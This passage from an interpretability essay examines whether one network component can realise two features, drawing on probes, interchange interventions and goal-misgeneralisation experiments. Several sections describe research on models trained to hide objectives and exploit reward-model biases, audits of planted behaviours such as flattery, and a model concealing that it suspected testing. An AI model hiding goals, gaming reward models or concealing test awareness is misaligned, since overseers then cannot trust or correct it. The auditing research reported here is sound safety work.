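These agents clearly pursued more than one kind of object. But a single scale of scores could come from one mechanism that adds up the values of colours and shapes, or from several competing mechanisms. Brown and Young explain the preferences with a few hidden variables that change during training, but these variables are part of a model of the agents' choices, and nobody has matched them to parts of the networks.

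When two goals agree during training, it is also hard to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

If an agent's policy is simple enough, one can read it to check which goal the agent has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, on a grid where the goal and some lava never moved. The agent solved the task, but the tree showed that it hadn't learned the general goal. It learned to solve varied grids after training with the goal and the lava in different places.

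### Keys as means and as ends

Langosco and colleagues used another game to test whether an agent would pursue a means as a goal. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but in the test this ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys it already had.

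The agent collected spare keys, which it would have ignored if it had wanted keys only to open chests. It also opened chests, so it seems to have had two goals, one of which had started as a means to the other. Alternatively, its beliefs may have been at fault, because it had not learned that spare keys are useless. The agent even tried to collect keys it already had, which fits the first explanation better, though these attempts could also have been errors of perception.

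The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested did better. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal square, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it picked up the key in only 17% of attempts. But 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key, and when two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. So the model mostly used keys as a means to the goal, but kept a weak tendency to go for them when they had no use. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

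### Objectives in prompts and in weights

The experiments on grids put the target in the prompt. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) also used the prompt to give language models a main task, a hidden objective and instructions to keep that objective secret. The researchers could change either objective by changing the text, so the obvious explanation is that the models have a general ability to pursue whatever the prompt describes. A model with this ability can pursue two objectives without a separate mechanism for each.

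Finding where the model holds such a target is difficult. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe that could roughly locate the goal square from a single layer's activations. But patching single layers at the positions where the probe worked didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either where the prompt described the grid or just before the model's answer. The activations that the probe read therefore contained information about the goal, but didn't by themselves make the model pursue it.

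Training can also put an objective into the weights. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from fictional documents that reward models had many odd preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then rewarded it for acting on some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. Four teams audited the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it.

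The model also began to act on preferences it had never been rewarded for, and on new ones that the researchers described in a prompt. This suggests that it had one general goal, pleasing reward models, which it could apply to different preferences, because a collection of separate habits wouldn't extend to new ones.

Other researchers at Anthropic later traced some of the mechanisms. Features related to the biases were active in practically every conversation. One of the model's untrained preferences was to end a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, and suppressing these features cut the probability that it would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The preference for chocolate worked differently because the model had received rewards for it. When the model was asked for the best soup ingredient, most of the support for the answer "chocolate" came from pathways that didn't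 involve the bias features, but suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The chocolate answer is the clearest example here of two mechanisms producing the same output, one for pleasing reward models and one closer to a habit of mentioning chocolate. A further test would be to tell the model that reward models now dislike chocolate. If it still recommended chocolate, it would no longer be doing so to please them.

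In a separate experiment with an open model, Anthropic found that the objective again generalised, and identified a feature related to exploiting reward models. Anthropic didn't run an audit, so it is unclear whether the feature would have helped anyone discover the objective.

### Audits and traces

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%.

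Tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting tools, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. One of the better activation-reading tools was the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested oracles on tasks including recovering secret words and detecting how fine-tuning had changed a model's behaviour. In AuditBench, oracles did better than conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

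A successful audit in AuditBench identifies a behaviour, which may not be a goal. A model might flatter people out of habit or because it aims to win their trust, and "flattery" would be a correct guess either way. Since each model had only one planted behaviour, the benchmark also doesn't test whether an auditor could tell one goal from two.

A similar question remains open about the traces that training leaves inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The researchers averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it write text like its finetuning data. An AI investigator given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the training objective as one that could only prompt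 the models.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". These words reveal the subject of the training, but training a model to warn people against risky investments might leave much the same trace. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them. This sometimes also made the model worse at learning the intended objective, but in other cases the model apparently learned it with little trace.

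## What must be shown before two features are attributed to one component

Finding information in a component is not enough to show what the component represents. For example, someone can read the subject of a model's fine-tuning from its activations and still not know which goal the training produced. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for representation: the component carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the component could misrepresent the property. She offers these as testable conditions that many philosophers accept in some form, not as a full theory of representation.

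### Information, use and error

The test for information is a probe. Let $Z$ be a property, such as whether a noun is plural, and let $h$ be the component's activation vector. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H$ stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new examples can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so $h$ carries at least $H(Z)$ minus that loss in information about $Z$. If half of all nouns are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that $h$ carries at least 0.8 bits about whether a noun is plural.

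This condition is too weak by itself. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it for the tree. Activations also preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe could learn to predict nearly any property from them. Harding describes a common safeguard, the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe can learn random labels, it can memorise, so its success with the real labels shows little about the network.

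To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would change the activation vector so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties predict roughly what they did before. The output should then get worse in the way one would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it was using the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should move both towards 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not show this use, because the model would still be treating the subject as singular.

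The clause about other properties matters most when features share a component. In another of Harding's examples, BERT assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are plural, and the difference disappears. But the same change might also have scrambled what the activations encode about the sentence's structure, including which noun is the subject. Without a control for this, the researcher would attribute the effect to the loss of plural information when the structural damage had caused it.

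*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) attempted this kind of test on BERT. The researchers altered what the model's word representations encoded about the boundaries of relative clauses and tried to keep everything else the same. BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs then changed in line with English grammar. This is much better evidence than a probe provides, though nobody can check that every other property stayed the same.

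Harding's example of misrepresentation is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT classifies it as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT misrepresents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one changes the activation vector until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the explanation passes the test.

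The mere possibility of error is a weak condition. A neuron that fires at random could be called wrong about cats half the time, but this is a mistake only if something treats its firing as a sign of a cat. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the condition on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes or failures. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a component represents anything, but errors are among the few things that can separate two candidate contents. If 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, represents both cats and cars, it should be possible for the network to be wrong about one and right about the other.

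### Selectivity, minimality and separability

Researchers often also require selectivity, meaning that a component responds to the feature and to little else. Templeton and colleagues tested this in Claude 3 Sonnet by having another model rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a dictionary entry matched the entry's description. They also checked that changing the entry's activation changed the model's behaviour in a way that fit the description. The behavioural check is necessary because a perfectly selective cat detector could have outgoing weights of zero and so contribute nothing to the network.

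Requiring the whole component to be selective is also too strict. 4e:55 often fires when there is no cat, so this requirement would rule out shared neurons before anyone examined them. It makes more sense to require that the interventions be selective. An intervention that changes the information about cats that later layers use should leave the information about cars unchanged, which is again Harding's control.

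Requiring a proposed realiser to be minimal removes idle parts, but it doesn't guarantee that each remaining part carries information about the feature. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1.5)$, where $a_1$ is 1 if the picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and $a_2$ is always 1. The output is 0.5 with a cat and 0 without one. Ablating $a_2$ by setting it to 0 makes the output 0 for every picture, so $a_2$ belongs to the minimal realiser of the response to cats. Yet $a_2$ carries no information about cats, because its value is the same for every picture.

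Two features are separable if either can be changed without changing the other. Separability alone is weak evidence that a component has both features, because activations can be changed separately along any two perpendicular directions, even if neither direction is related to the input or the output.

No one of these conditions is enough, then, and a claim about two features requires evidence on each feature in turn. Showing that a component realises the pair isn't a short cut, since the conjunct principle holds only on some readings of "realise". Shi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about features in general. They distinguish six claims:

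- the activations encode the feature;
- a given kind of decoder can recover its value;
- researchers have found its actual direction;
- replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour;
- changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway;
- the whole account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to.

They warn that each of these claims does not always imply the ones before it. For example, a decoder may recover a feature's values even when the data can't determine which directions the network used.

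### Swapping values between runs

Many tests of use are now interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the researcher predicts the result from an explicit algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items, in which the network has to say whether "items 1 and 2 match" has the same truth value as "items 3 and 4 match". One possible algorithm first computes a variable $L$, which is true if the left pair matches, and then compares it with the right pair. To test whether some component holds $L$, one proceeds as follows:

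1. Choose a base input, such as P Q R R. The left pair doesn't match and the right pair does, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a source input, such as S S T U. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is again "no".
3. Work out what the algorithm would do with the base input if $L$ had its value from the source. $L$ would be true, and the right pair still matches, so the answer would be "yes".
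4. Run the network on the source input and record the component's activation.
5. Run the network on the base input, but replace the component's activation with the recorded one.
6. Check whether the network now answers "yes".

This test is demanding because the network outputs "no" for both inputs without an intervention, so it can't pass just by copying the source's answer. The researcher repeats the procedure with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the accuracy is high for all the variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that interventions on the algorithm and on the network have corresponding effects.

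A variable may not line up with individual neurons. The usual method, distributed alignment search, therefore learns a map $\phi$ that rotates the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Swapping in values from real inputs avoids some of the unnatural activations that ablation produces. But Harding points out that swapping assumes the network represented the source input correctly. If it had also mistaken the noun in the source sentence for a verb, the swap would transfer that error.

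In the definitions of causal abstraction that Sutter and colleagues use, different variables of an algorithm must correspond to non-overlapping sets of neurons or, after the map, non-overlapping sets of coordinates. A layer can therefore contain two variables, but a single coordinate can't correspond to two variables of the same algorithm. Because the definitions exclude this, the method can't discover that one part has two contents within a single explanation. Attributing two features to one coordinate would require two algorithms that both fit, as in the small XOR networks with many valid circuits.

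### The dormant pathway

Swapping a single direction can produce a convincing effect in a component that plays no part in the normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, calls this an interpretability illusion. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes only how far the activation extends along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, v$$

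Suppose a component has two neurons. Neuron 1's activation is 1 for the source and 0 for the base, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it is disconnected. Neuron 2 has an outgoing weight of 1, but its activation is 0 for every ordinary input, so it is dormant. The source vector is therefore (1, 0) and the base vector is (0, 0), and only the second number affects later layers.

| What the researcher patches | Resulting vector | What later layers read |
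|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole component | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the inputs, and the diagonal direction writes half of that difference into the dormant neuron. The output then changes as if the researcher had edited a variable that the network uses. A search for the direction with the largest effect would find this one. Makelov and colleagues show that the problem also affects subspaces with several dimensions, including in a language model that chooses between two names.

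In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that explanations most people would accept can count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. To illustrate the first objection, suppose that later layers in the example instead read the component along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees from the direction in which the inputs differ. Patching the whole component now changes the reading by 0.5, so the component does transmit the feature. Patching only along the direction halfway between those two changes the reading by 0.75, the most that any single direction can. This overstates the effect by half, even though it is correct to attribute the feature to the component.

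An exaggerated effect therefore does not prove that a component is idle. A sensible precaution is to patch the whole component as well, and to check separately that the direction's activation varies with the feature and that later layers normally respond to that variation. These tests are especially important for claims that two features share a component, because a dormant pathway could make a component that serves one feature appear to serve a second.

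### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires $\phi$ to be a rotation, and some features may not lie along straight lines. If $\phi$ can be any reversible map, they prove, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
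- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough for its parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network gets the task right.

The proof relies on the fact that if no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input. The map can then do all the work of the algorithm, like a very large lookup table. It identifies which inputs the swapped activations came from, determines what the algorithm would answer, and supplies an activation vector that makes the network give that answer.

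Sutter and colleagues came close to training such a map in practice. On the matching task, they used maps made of reversible neural networks and got over 80% accuracy from a small network with random weights. They then used the task of choosing between two names to test Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet the maps aligned them with an algorithm for it. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size.

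Accuracy stayed at around 50%, even with nonlinear maps, for an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the activations seemed to contain the item. So the failure isn't a reason to think that the network works differently.

These results undermine a claim that one component realises two features if the only evidence is that both can be found using some map. With unrestricted maps, one could find any pair of features in any sufficiently rich layer. Wilson had a similar worry about realisation. If enough of the system counted as background, which corresponds to the map here, any neuron could realise any state.

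The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations. When Sutter and colleagues did this, they came close to perfect alignment on the names only in the fully trained model. But the restriction assumes that networks encode features linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out, and it would miss any nonlinear features. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and don't think anyone has a principled solution.

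Researchers can partly address this problem with methods mostly borrowed from the debate about probes. They can test whether the map also learns random targets, report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, or compare a trained network with a random one. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, but one- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later. The simplicity of the map that suffices is therefore some evidence of what the network learned, even though the existence of a map is almost none.

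Testing on new inputs should also help, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would generalise. But random models still passed when Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out inputs. A harder test would be to train the map on some names and sentence patterns and evaluate it on others.

### Two tasks and one component

Suppose a language model has to choose between "is" and "are" after a noun, and later between "it" and "they" for the same noun. Both choices usually depend on whether the noun is plural. The network could have one variable for both tasks or two variables that nearly always agree. The following invented accuracies for two imaginary networks show how removing a component, and then single directions within it, could help to tell these possibilities apart.

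| What the researcher removes | Split network: verbs | Split network: pronouns | Joint network: verbs | Joint network: pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| The whole component | 52% | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| The direction that matters most for verbs | 54% | 94% | 55% | 54% |
| The direction that matters most for pronouns | 95% | 53% | 55% | 53% |

Removing the whole component reduces performance on both tasks to chance in both networks, so this result can't distinguish the networks. It might not show that the component is involved in plurals at all, because the removal could have stopped later layers from working on any task. A researcher should therefore check that the model can still do an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers, after the removal.

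In the split network, removing one direction harms only the verbs, and removing another harms only the pronouns. This supports two realisers in one carrier, because the features share the component but each has its own direction in it. The evidence would be stronger if swapping the verb direction between a singular and a plural sentence changed "is" to "are" without affecting the pronoun, and swapping the pronoun direction changed the pronoun without affecting the verb. Both removal results matter because if one removal harmed only the verbs but none harmed only the pronouns, the pronouns might have a backup elsewhere.

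In the joint network, the researcher finds no direction that affects one task without the other. This suggests one realiser with two roles, but the search may have missed a split because it covered only linear directions or used a dictionary that merged the two features. The evidence would be stronger if moving the activation gradually along the shared direction shifted both choices together, and if both later subcircuits could be traced back to the same reading.

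Some natural sentences also pair a singular verb with a plural pronoun. Many Americans, for example, would write "The team is happy because they won". The split network can represent this by giving its two directions different values. If the joint network gets such sentences right, something outside the component must make the verb and pronoun differ. Getting one of the words wrong would be evidence for a single variable.

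Some results would not show whether two features belong to one component. Suppose that removing one direction lowered accuracy to 70% on verbs and 83% on pronouns, while removing another lowered it to 81% on verbs and 69% on pronouns. The network could have two variables whose directions overlap, or one variable used for both tasks, along with other parts that help one task more than the other. More accurate measurements of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

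Perfect separation can also be too easy to achieve. Suppose the verb subcircuit reads the component along $r_1 = (1, 0.02)$ and the pronoun subcircuit reads it along $r_2 = (1, -0.02)$. These directions are almost the same, and the small difference may be an accident of training. Yet adding the vector $(0.5, 25)$ to the activations changes the verb reading by $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and the pronoun reading by $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Some vector will separate the readings like this whenever the two directions aren't parallel. If ordinary activations have lengths of around 1, the effect of a change of length 25 isn't evidence of how the network normally works. A split should count only if changes of an ordinary size produce it, which is a good reason to prefer swapping activations between real inputs.

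Even a conclusive result for the joint network would establish only how many variables there are to intervene on. It would leave open whether this is a single feature, "plural", with two uses, or two features with the same realiser in this layer, which is the same question that came up with the red fire engines.

### Three positions

On one view, every component has a single feature once researchers have found the right components. Those who look for these components in directions or pieces of weights can treat neurons shared by several features as a sign that neurons are the wrong components. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reaches a similar conclusion but argues that neurons are mostly the right ones.

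In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Many apparent mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the first and last of these, they would look unrelated.

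Cammarata also helped describe the car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over dog neurons. In the new essay, Cammarata withdraws the interpretation of this as superposition because no later neuron reads the combination back out. In Harding's terms, the information was present but the network did not use it. Cammarata also found that after changing the architecture, but not the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

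This seriously challenges the standard examples, but the percentages are less decisive than they look because, as Cammarata says, they depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. The essay also counts poles, apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job on each side could be counted as clean twice. The Information's headline, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reflects how far the work is from consensus.

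Others hold that one component can realise several features, the converse of multiple realisability, in which several different things can realise one state. Harding accepts that distinct contents can have the same vehicle, even when the contents are uncorrelated. But her vehicles are whole patterns of activation, so someone who counts directions as components could accept all her examples and still assign one feature to each direction. The joint network supports the position better, because dividing it more finely doesn't separate the features. Harding allows for such cases too, and says that if one can't change one property while controlling for another, it may be indeterminate which of them the component represents.

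On a third view, the number of features depends on what one wants to explain. Harding's account is close to this view, since she defines use relative to a task and lets the researcher's interests affect how strong the evidence must be. The joint network's variable is then about verbs when the task is predicting verbs, and about pronouns when the task is predicting pronouns. *Representation in large language models* objects that including the task in the criteria makes attributions less general, and so less useful for explanation. If a component represented number for one task, we would still have to establish whether it did so for another.

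This objection has some force, because the same variable explains both choices in the joint network, and attributing a feature separately for each task would hide that. Researchers can reasonably choose to describe a network in terms of neurons, directions or whole layers depending on their purposes, but those purposes don't affect whether removing a direction impairs the network's choice of verbs without impairing its choice of pronouns. The purpose-relative view is most plausible for disagreements that remain once all such results are known, such as whether "plural" with two uses is one feature or two.

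### What researchers now attempt

Few published attributions meet all these conditions. Templeton and colleagues, for example, acknowledged that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether their dictionary entries captured the model's computation. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress directly.

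Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026 (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Another is that the company has to investigate what models were "thinking" in real cases of unwanted behaviour. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of how networks produce behaviour, and easier to translate activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

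*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they corroborated such findings with independent methods.

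The corroboration is important because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text preserves information from the activation vector, which is Harding's first condition, but not that the model uses that information. A description that mentioned both a plural verb and a plural pronoun also would not show whether the model had one variable or two. This may not matter to an auditor who only needs to know that a model suspects a test, but it would matter to someone who wanted to remove the suspicion without changing the rest of the model.
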